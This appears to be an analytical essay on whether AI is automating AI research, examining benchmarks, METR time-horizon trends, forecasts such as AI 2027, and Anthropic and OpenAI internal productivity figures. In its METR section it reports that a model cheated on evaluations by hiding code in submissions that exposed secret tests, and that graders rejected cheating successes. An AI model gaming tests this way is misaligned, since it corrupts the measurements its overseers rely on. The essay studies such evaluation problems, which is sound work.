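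CORE-Bench's task is narrower than reproducing research in general. Siegel and colleagues chose only papers whose code was known to work and ran in under 45 minutes, which *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls a clear selection bias. Outside the benchmark, code often doesn't work. In a 2022 challenge that Siegel and colleagues examined, only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data were completely reproducible. When a rerun gives a different number from the paper, a researcher has to decide whether the paper or the rerun is wrong, whereas on CORE-Bench the AI can always assume that the mistake is its own.

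### Three tests of building and training models

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to research because the AI has to decide what to try. It consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given set of data. The AI receives the problem and the data and has 24 hours to submit its predictions (*AutoMLGen*, 2025). A program scores the predictions and works out where they would have placed among the human entries. The main score is the share of contests in which the AI would have won at least a bronze medal.

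The rise from 16.9% to 64.4% again reflects both newer models and newer harnesses. The comparison with people is also approximate, because the benchmark makes its own split of the data into training and test sets, so the AI and the human competitors faced different test data. *FML-bench* (2025) objects that MLE-bench emphasises work such as managing data and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from an understanding of machine learning. That would matter more in a test of scientific insight than in a test of AI R&D, where people spend much of their time on such work.

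PostTrainBench is the closest of the five to what AI companies do. An agent receives one of four small language models that has had only its first stage of training. It must train the model further to score as high as possible on one of seven benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and programming. The companies that made these models also trained them further, and their published versions average 51%. The best agents, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reached 25% to 28% in April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

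These figures show only that AI achieves about half of the human score, whereas Clark says that it achieves about half of the human improvement. If the untrained models scored 10% (an invented figure), the best agent would have added 18 points and the human researchers 41, so the agent would have achieved 44% of the human improvement. The agents were well behind even though they had the advantage of training for a single benchmark, while the companies wanted a model that would be useful for many things.

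In the training-speed test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same program, which trains a small language model on ordinary processors. The model has to make the program as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025. Later models reached 16.5 times in November, 30 times in February 2026 and 52 times in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The trend is easier to interpret than those of SWE-bench and CORE-Bench because the starting program never changes. However, Anthropic designs and runs the test itself.

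The size of the multiple means less than it seems to. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. If the original took 100 minutes, a version 2.9 times faster takes about 34 minutes, one 30 times faster takes 3.3 and one 52 times faster takes 1.9. Going from 30 to 52 therefore saves less than a minute and a half. Engineers have also spent years tuning the code that trains frontier models, so it contains far less waste to remove. The human figure covers at most a day's work, so it doesn't show what a person could do in a week.

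### What the five tests have in common

In each of these tests, someone else has chosen the goal. The bug report describes the fault, the Kaggle contest specifies the quantity to predict, and Anthropic asks for speed. The AI also gets quick feedback as it works, and a program scores the final result. Even in SWE-bench and CORE-Bench, which hide the final answers, an agent can check within minutes whether the bug is gone or the code runs.

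In the earlier example of the long mathematics solutions, an AI that does well on the five benchmarks could probably have written the filter, repaired the training code and trained the two small models. PostTrainBench would also have required it to choose the data. But the benchmarks don't test whether it would have noticed the problem, or whether it could tell if a three-point gain would hold in a model many times larger. Charles Foster of METR made a related point about RE-Bench, another set of AI research tasks, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Because those tasks are self-contained and easy to check, he regarded good results as an early warning and thought a big gap remained between the benchmark and what AI R&D would need.

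As Salvaggio pointed out, companies also train their models on problems that a program can check, which helps explain why the scores rise so quickly. Clark concedes that one kind of work, rewriting low-level code to run faster on AI chips, is unusually well suited to AI because the results are easy to verify. Results on all five benchmarks are also easy to verify, to varying degrees.

### Does the joint trend make up for the flaws?

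Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws but says that what matters is the trend across all of them. This is a good answer to defects that differ from test to test. Leaked patches could inflate SWE-bench scores, but they cannot make a training program run faster. Regrading explains some of the rise on CORE-Bench but not the rise on MLE-bench. Unrelated faults are unlikely to have produced steep gains on all the benchmarks at about the same time, so the most likely explanation is that AI has become much better at well-specified technical work.

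Adding more benchmarks doesn't correct a flaw they all share. Suppose that each benchmark has an independent error of about 10 points in measuring AI's ability to do research, and that all of them also overstate it by 10 points because none of them tests the choice of problem (both figures are invented). Averaging five benchmarks cuts the typical independent error to 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, but the shared error stays at 10 points no matter how many are averaged. Anthropic's observation that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve shares this weakness, because the most disputed abilities are the hardest to measure.

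Progress also looks less uniform on a broader set of tests. AstaBench, run by the non-profit research institute Ai2, covers several kinds of scientific work. The best overall score in spring 2026 was 58.0%. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) reports that top scores had improved substantially but unevenly since the previous year, with a large rise in the category for writing and running code.

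The trend across the benchmarks is good evidence for Clark's view that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, but the maintainers' verdicts give reason to doubt that it can automate all of it. His forecast of full automation also depends on his view that most research is the kind of methodical work that scores well on the benchmarks, and the benchmarks cannot test that view.

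## How are trends in task length turned into dates?

METR's "time horizon" expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This measure has no upper limit, whereas a SWE-bench score of 94% cannot rise much further, so nobody can extend that benchmark's trend to 2028. If the time horizon keeps growing at a steady rate, simple arithmetic gives the date at which AI will manage tasks of a week, a month or a year. Anthropic's extrapolation to tasks of several weeks in 2027 uses this method, as did the AI Futures Project's forecasts until August 2026.

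### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It uses 170 automatically scored tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out the script from a list of four files. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

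METR paid professionals with about five years of experience to do most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the length of the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR (2026) showed, in a note on its statistical assumptions, that solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other reliability: t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80% reliability, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

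Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the gap is fivefold, β is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, and would complete about 90% of one-hour tasks and about 26% of 40-hour tasks. If the curve held at the extremes, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three and a half minutes or less. METR cannot check this because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

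A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, with a measured horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again therefore helps less than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success.

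### How fast the horizon doubles

The horizons of leading models lie close to a straight line when plotted against release date on a logarithmic scale, which means they have grown exponentially. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

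Growth has been faster in recent years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend for different periods.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first figure in the last column still uses the original tasks for models from before 2023. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time since 2023 after that correction as about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. A forecaster can therefore defend a doubling time of seven months using the whole record or four months using only the recent part.

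The recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January update, attributed it to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. The essay argued that companies could not keep expanding this training so quickly for much longer, so the doubling time would probably return to seven months in 2026 or 2027.

### Working out a date

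Metavert puts the corrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 hours METR first reported. If the horizon doubles every d months, it will be 12 × 2^(m/d) hours after m months. In December 2026, ten months later, it would be 12 × 2^(10/7), or about 32 hours, with a doubling time of seven months, and 12 × 2^(10/4), or about 68 hours, with a doubling time of four months.

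The same formula can be rearranged to give a date. Reaching a horizon of H hours takes d × log₂(H/12) months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Horizon in December 2026 | 40 hours (a week) | 167 hours (a month) | 2,000 hours (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 121 hours | July 2026 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
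| 4 months | 68 hours | September 2026 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | 32 hours | February 2027 | April 2028 | May 2030 |

Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the doubling time. If the true horizon in February had been 24 hours, every date would be one doubling time earlier. METR's correction from 14.5 to 12 hours delayed the date for month-long tasks by only about a month at the four-month pace. Requiring 80% reliability has a larger effect because it lowers the starting point to 2.4 hours. Models would then reach month-long tasks in February 2028 at the faster pace and August 2029 at the slower one.

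In 2025 Kwa and colleagues made a similar calculation from the models they had then. Their central estimate for month-long tasks was mid-2029, though the trend of 2024 and 2025 alone pointed to 2027 or even late 2026. They warned that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks resembled real work, neither of which the calculation included. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of software economics, extended the trend to year-long tasks and recalculated it 10,000 times with different selections of models. It cautions that the resulting range of dates reflects only variation between models, not uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. Because they omit such uncertainties, published ranges for these dates are too narrow.

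### What METR has measured since

A test on past data favours the faster trend. On the enlarged task set, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. Ten months later, that would have grown to 5.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 11.4 hours if it doubled every four. Opus 4.6, tested against those projections, had a horizon of about 12 hours. This compares only two models, each with a wide margin of error, but it agrees with the trend since 2023.

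The next measurement reached the limit of the test. In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR does not give precise estimates above that length. The result fits both the slower pace, which extrapolates to 13 hours for March, and the faster one, which extrapolates to 14.

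The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated a much longer horizon for the same model, 87 hours, which is above the top of METR's interval. It also cited Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview had completed two of three AI R&D tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours, but three tasks are too few to determine a horizon.

In June, METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. The horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The extrapolations for late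 June, about 19 and 27 hours, fall between the first two.

METR replaced the old plot in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the original set. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The old task set could not have shown this, because the extrapolations for December, 32 and 68 hours, are both well above 16 hours.

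### How AI 2027 gets from coding to research

A date for month-long software tasks doesn't by itself give a date for automated research. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described one way to get from the first to the second in *AI 2027*. In their scenario, AI takes over coding completely, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still put more than half its probability on later years.

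The AI Futures Project published a more explicit model in December 2025. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers. The original version assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, so a slower build-up of chips would delay progress. A forecaster chose the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model calculated when there would be enough effective compute to reach it.

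The forecaster also had to decide whether each doubling would take less time than the last. Suppose that an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year. That is 9.7 doublings from the 2.4 hours of February 2026. If each doubling takes four months, the milestone arrives in spring 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in March 2028, and if each later one takes 10% more, it arrives in early 2031. The three versions would look almost the same over the first two or three doublings, so it is hard to tell them apart using past data.

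The argument for assuming that doubling times shrink is that a system as capable as a person at everything would have no limit on task length, but a horizon that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. METR's note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing the parameter that controls this effect could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's own model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model.

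To get from automated coding to automated research, the model needs further assumptions about how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and how much research benefits from better taste. In August 2026, for example, Lifland raised his estimate of the advantage of the best human taste over the median from 3.7 times to 4 times. In the model, faster research then increases effective compute, which brings the later milestones closer. METR's tasks provide little evidence about any of these quantities, and some critics also argue that automating coding would speed up research much less than the scenario assumes.

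### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in their AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75%.

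Kokotajlo had meanwhile brought forward his date for the automated coder, partly by lowering the threshold. He and his colleagues reported in the spring that he had cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, without any improvement in the models.

In August the group switched from relying mainly on time horizons to giving the most weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The threshold in this method is much less arbitrary, but coding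 uplift is harder to measure than success on a fixed set of tasks.

The direction had reversed by November, when Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already accelerating research by an amount their scenario did not reach until five months later. That figure covers one quantity at one company, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 75%, which combines many indicators of progress across the field. Longer task horizons played little part in the group's biggest change of mind.

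### Too few long tasks

METR's enlarged set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the others. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours for cheating.

Kwa and colleagues reasonably reply that if the tasks are too easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. At the four-month pace, an error of that size moves the date for month-long tasks by about five months.

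The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional and bias the slope. The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Equal steps on the graph may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the success rates of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range, but barely changed between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they point out that nobody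 knows how difficulty changes beyond about 30 hours, where the existing tasks end. The dates in the table would be earlier if difficulty barely rises there, and later if it rises steeply.

### Is succeeding half the time enough?

An agent that fails half its tasks cannot replace an engineer. But if the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, requiring 80% success only delays the predicted date. Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times for the two horizons, 204 and 207 days. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* later pointed out that progress at 80% seemed to have slowed after o3, while progress at 50% had not. If the 80% horizon is now growing more slowly, dates based on the 50% horizon are too early for work that needs reliability.

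Reliability matters more when results are harder to check. A company can test a software patch and discard it if it fails, so a 50% success rate may be quite useful. In the hypothetical experiment on long mathematics solutions, an agent that reached a wrong conclusion half the time would be of little use unless someone could tell which conclusions were wrong. Research includes a good deal of work that is similarly hard to check.

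### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a scoring program. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning is most effective on work that can be scored automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people nonetheless share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

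Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks, which had more of these features, but they improved at about the same rate on messy and clean ones. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points. One reading of these results is that messiness delays automation but doesn't prevent it. For example, if the 50% horizon for some kind of research work were 30 times shorter than for software, it would lag by 4.9 doublings, which is 20 months at the faster pace and 34 at the slower one.

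The argument depends on the trends staying parallel, and even METR's messier tasks were scored automatically. The November results are less encouraging. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a routine task for its own researchers, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results show a gap at only one point in time, not whether it is closing.

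METR's human workers were also new to the projects they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues used real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI agents performed as the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon equals 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work for someone who knows the project well. Researchers at an AI company know their own code well, so a month-long horizon would cover much less than a month of their work.

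### Which horizon would count as automated research?

Getting a date from a trend requires choosing the time horizon it must reach, and forecasters disagree about which to use. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. *METR Time Horizons* includes a guess that a six-month horizon would roughly double the speed of a company's research. Kokotajlo first required a horizon of three years for an automated coder and later one year, both at 80% reliability. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches one month at 50% reliability in May 2027 and three years at 80% reliability in November 2029. The choice of threshold therefore moves the date by two and a half years, which is more than changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves the date for month-long tasks.

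The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, which is one reason it turned to coding uplift. Automated research is even harder to express as a task length. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because many people could solve them at the same time. A year-long research programme consists partly of such short tasks, and an AI with a horizon of a few days might do most of them. The rest is deciding which tasks to do next based on the results. METR's original tasks didn't test this, because they all came with a goal and a scoring rule.

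## What do the companies' own figures show?

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what AI can do in tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on what AI does in their own work, where the tasks aren't prepared in advance. These figures are more direct evidence of whether AI is taking over AI R&D, but the companies chose what to count, and in several cases an AI did the judging.

| Figure | Company and date | What it counts | Who or what judged it |
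|---|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code | Anthropic, May 2026 | Lines added to the main codebase | Automatic tracking |
| 8 times as much code per engineer | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Lines added per day, compared with 2024 | Automatic tracking |
| 4 times as much output | Anthropic, March 2026 | Estimates by 130 research staff | The staff themselves |
| 76% success on open-ended tasks | Anthropic, May 2026 | Coding sessions with no corrections | Claude |
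| Claude led 26% of R&D work | Anthropic, August 2026 | Kinds of work, based on about 15,000 tasks | Claude |
| 57.9% on a self-improvement index | OpenAI, July 2026 | A mix of research tasks | OpenAI |
| 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | OpenAI, August 2026 | Hours that agents spent running | Automatic tracking |

### Counting lines of code

By Anthropic's count, Claude's share of the lines in the company's production code rose from the low single digits, in percent, before an early version of Claude Code was released in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The count is conservative because it misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. In its August 2026 risk report, the company attributed a "large majority"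 of its production code to Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The amount of code each engineer adds has also grown. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much per day as in 2024.

A high share of AI-written code can simply reflect a high volume of code. For example, an engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 might still write 100 by hand while Claude adds another 700. Total output is then eight times higher and Claude's share is 87.5%, even though the engineer still does all of the old work. The value of AI here depends entirely on how useful the extra lines are.

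Much of the extra code may be worth little. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Anthropic says that eight times the code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic also says that some of the work wouldn't have been done without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but since nobody would have done the work, the benefit is what the company gains from having fewer errors, not four years of saved labor.

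Anthropic fairly points out that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have no obvious reason to pad the count. Many of its staff also think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. People still have to review what Claude writes, and this has become a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude check every change as well. In Anthropic's test on its past code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

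Code output has also grown much faster than research output. Engineers were adding eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026, but the August risk report, according to Benzinga, described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Any estimate of research output based on code, including Kwa's estimate that researchers' output has more than doubled, depends on assumptions about how much of the job is coding.

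### Asking researchers how much AI helps

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from across its research teams on how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes.

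Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording or their own biases. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI. But nobody in the survey had recently done the same work with and without AI, so they had to estimate how long it would have taken without it. METR has found that such estimates can be badly wrong.

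METR's evidence comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%.

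A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it and felt like 80. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of 119/80, or about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, but the comparison shows roughly how far off a sincere estimate can be.

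The slowdown finding is now out of date because the programmers mostly used models from late 2024 and early 2025, which could do far less on their own than current ones. The gap between how fast people thought they were working and how fast they actually were is more likely to have lasted.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these estimates of the time saved unreliable and probably too low.

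The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to take part.

Withholding tasks from a trial makes AI's benefit look smaller, because people are most likely to withhold the tasks where AI helps most. If a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving would be only 14%.

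Timing the work had also become harder. A programmer may start one agent, turn to another task while it runs, and then check on a third, so the hours spent on any one task are hard to define. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presented the new data as part of an effort to improve how METR assesses the acceleration of AI R&D.

METR had an AI review records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff and estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR treats these figures as upper limits on the real gain because they include tasks that nobody would have done without AI. Anthropic's count of code is an upper limit for the same reason.

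### METR's criticism of an earlier survey

Anthropic had also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but to argue the opposite, that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to automate research and so the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

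METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one person's blank answer as a "no" in the summary, which made Anthropic's case look slightly stronger. METR objected, too, that the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The review doesn't apply to the survey with the fourfold median, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explicitly excludes Mythos Preview, the model in that survey. The later survey had 130 respondents, so sample size is less of a concern, but a larger sample doesn't correct a mistake that most respondents share.

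The two surveys also show that the company doesn't always benefit from a high number. A large gain from AI impresses investors, but a small one helps the company argue that a model is safe to release.

### What if the fourfold gain were real?

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt assumes the fourfold figure is correct and considers what would follow. He compares Anthropic using today's AI with a company that has no AI but whose employees do four hours of work in every hour, including the time they spend thinking and in meetings. The gain from AI is fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy to be either company.

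He then estimates the effect on AI progress. Faster staff still need compute for their experiments, so he assumes that

research progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is how much faster the staff work and C is the increase in compute for experiments. If L is 4 and compute stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. But Greenblatt attributes only two-thirds of AI progress to research, and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress would therefore be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times as fast.

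The exponents are uncertain. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible for labour, and across that range a fourfold gain would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

Greenblatt didn't believe the fourfold figure. His own rough guess was a gain of 1.55 times, which in his formula speeds up overall progress by only about 18%. He suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe the fourfold figure, he would cut his median estimate of the time until an automated coder from four years to 1.3, and until parity in AI R&D from five years to 2.5, mainly because it would mean that AI was already much more capable than he had thought.

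Greenblatt also found Anthropic's statements hard to reconcile. The company had said that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. If it meant the survey result of 4 times, the required gain would be about 40 times. Greenblatt's own formula gives only 5.3 times, and he says the AI Futures Project's model gives about eight. Either the survey's "4" doesn't measure what it appears to, or Anthropic has a very different model of how research speeds up. If Anthropic does have such a model, Greenblatt wants the company to publish it or have outsiders review it.

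The second explanation seems likely to me to be at least part of the answer.

People who say AI makes them four times as productive can mean several things. They may mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even if they would never have done some of it otherwise. They may also mean that AI is like having four times as many colleagues, which Greenblatt considers much less useful than having the same people work four times as fast.

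Later estimates have been higher than Greenblatt expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, but Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more in September, and METR put the pace of progress at about double in November. These estimates cover newer models and measure something different, so they don't confirm the March survey, but they make it harder to dismiss the staff's impressions as mere enthusiasm.

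### When Claude judges Claude

Anthropic's figure of 76% comes from real Claude Code sessions on its staff's most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In one session, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

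A separate Claude reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The success rate on these problems rose from about 26% to about 76% in six months. Some of that rise could be because people learned which problems are worth giving to Claude. They may also give it harder problems as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

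The method works well for a crash, because the jobs either run again or they don't. It works less well for questions such as why a model scores poorly on long mathematics problems. If Claude gives a convincing but wrong explanation and the researcher accepts it, the judge has no correction to detect. OpenAI, which also uses an AI to classify its researchers' sessions, leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. This probably removes much of the work that is hardest to check.

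### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure, in which companies report how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute.

The first of these uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Claude "leads" a task at AL4. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, AI at this level can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

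Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude rated the level of AI involvement. By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

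A generous judge could inflate the 26%, but generosity is less likely to explain the rise from under 1% if Anthropic rated both months the same way. The rise may still exaggerate how much Claude improved, because the index counts only work that reaches AL4. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a lot of it to that level.

This makes the index risky to extrapolate. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The work handed to Claude first was presumably the easiest to hand over, and the rest could take much longer.

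The share of tasks that AI leads also doesn't measure how important those tasks are. In the example of the long mathematics solutions, AI might lead in writing the filter, repairing the training code and training the small models. A person might still have to suspect the problem and decide whether a three-point gain was real. Most of the tasks would then be at AL4, but the project would still depend on that person.

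Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor measures like this one from inside the company. That would help with errors in the ratings, but the evaluators would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of work.

### OpenAI's index and its agents' working hours

OpenAI included a self-improvement index in its results for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, describes the index's tasks as finding faults in research systems, speeding up code for AI chips, improving training methods, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model.

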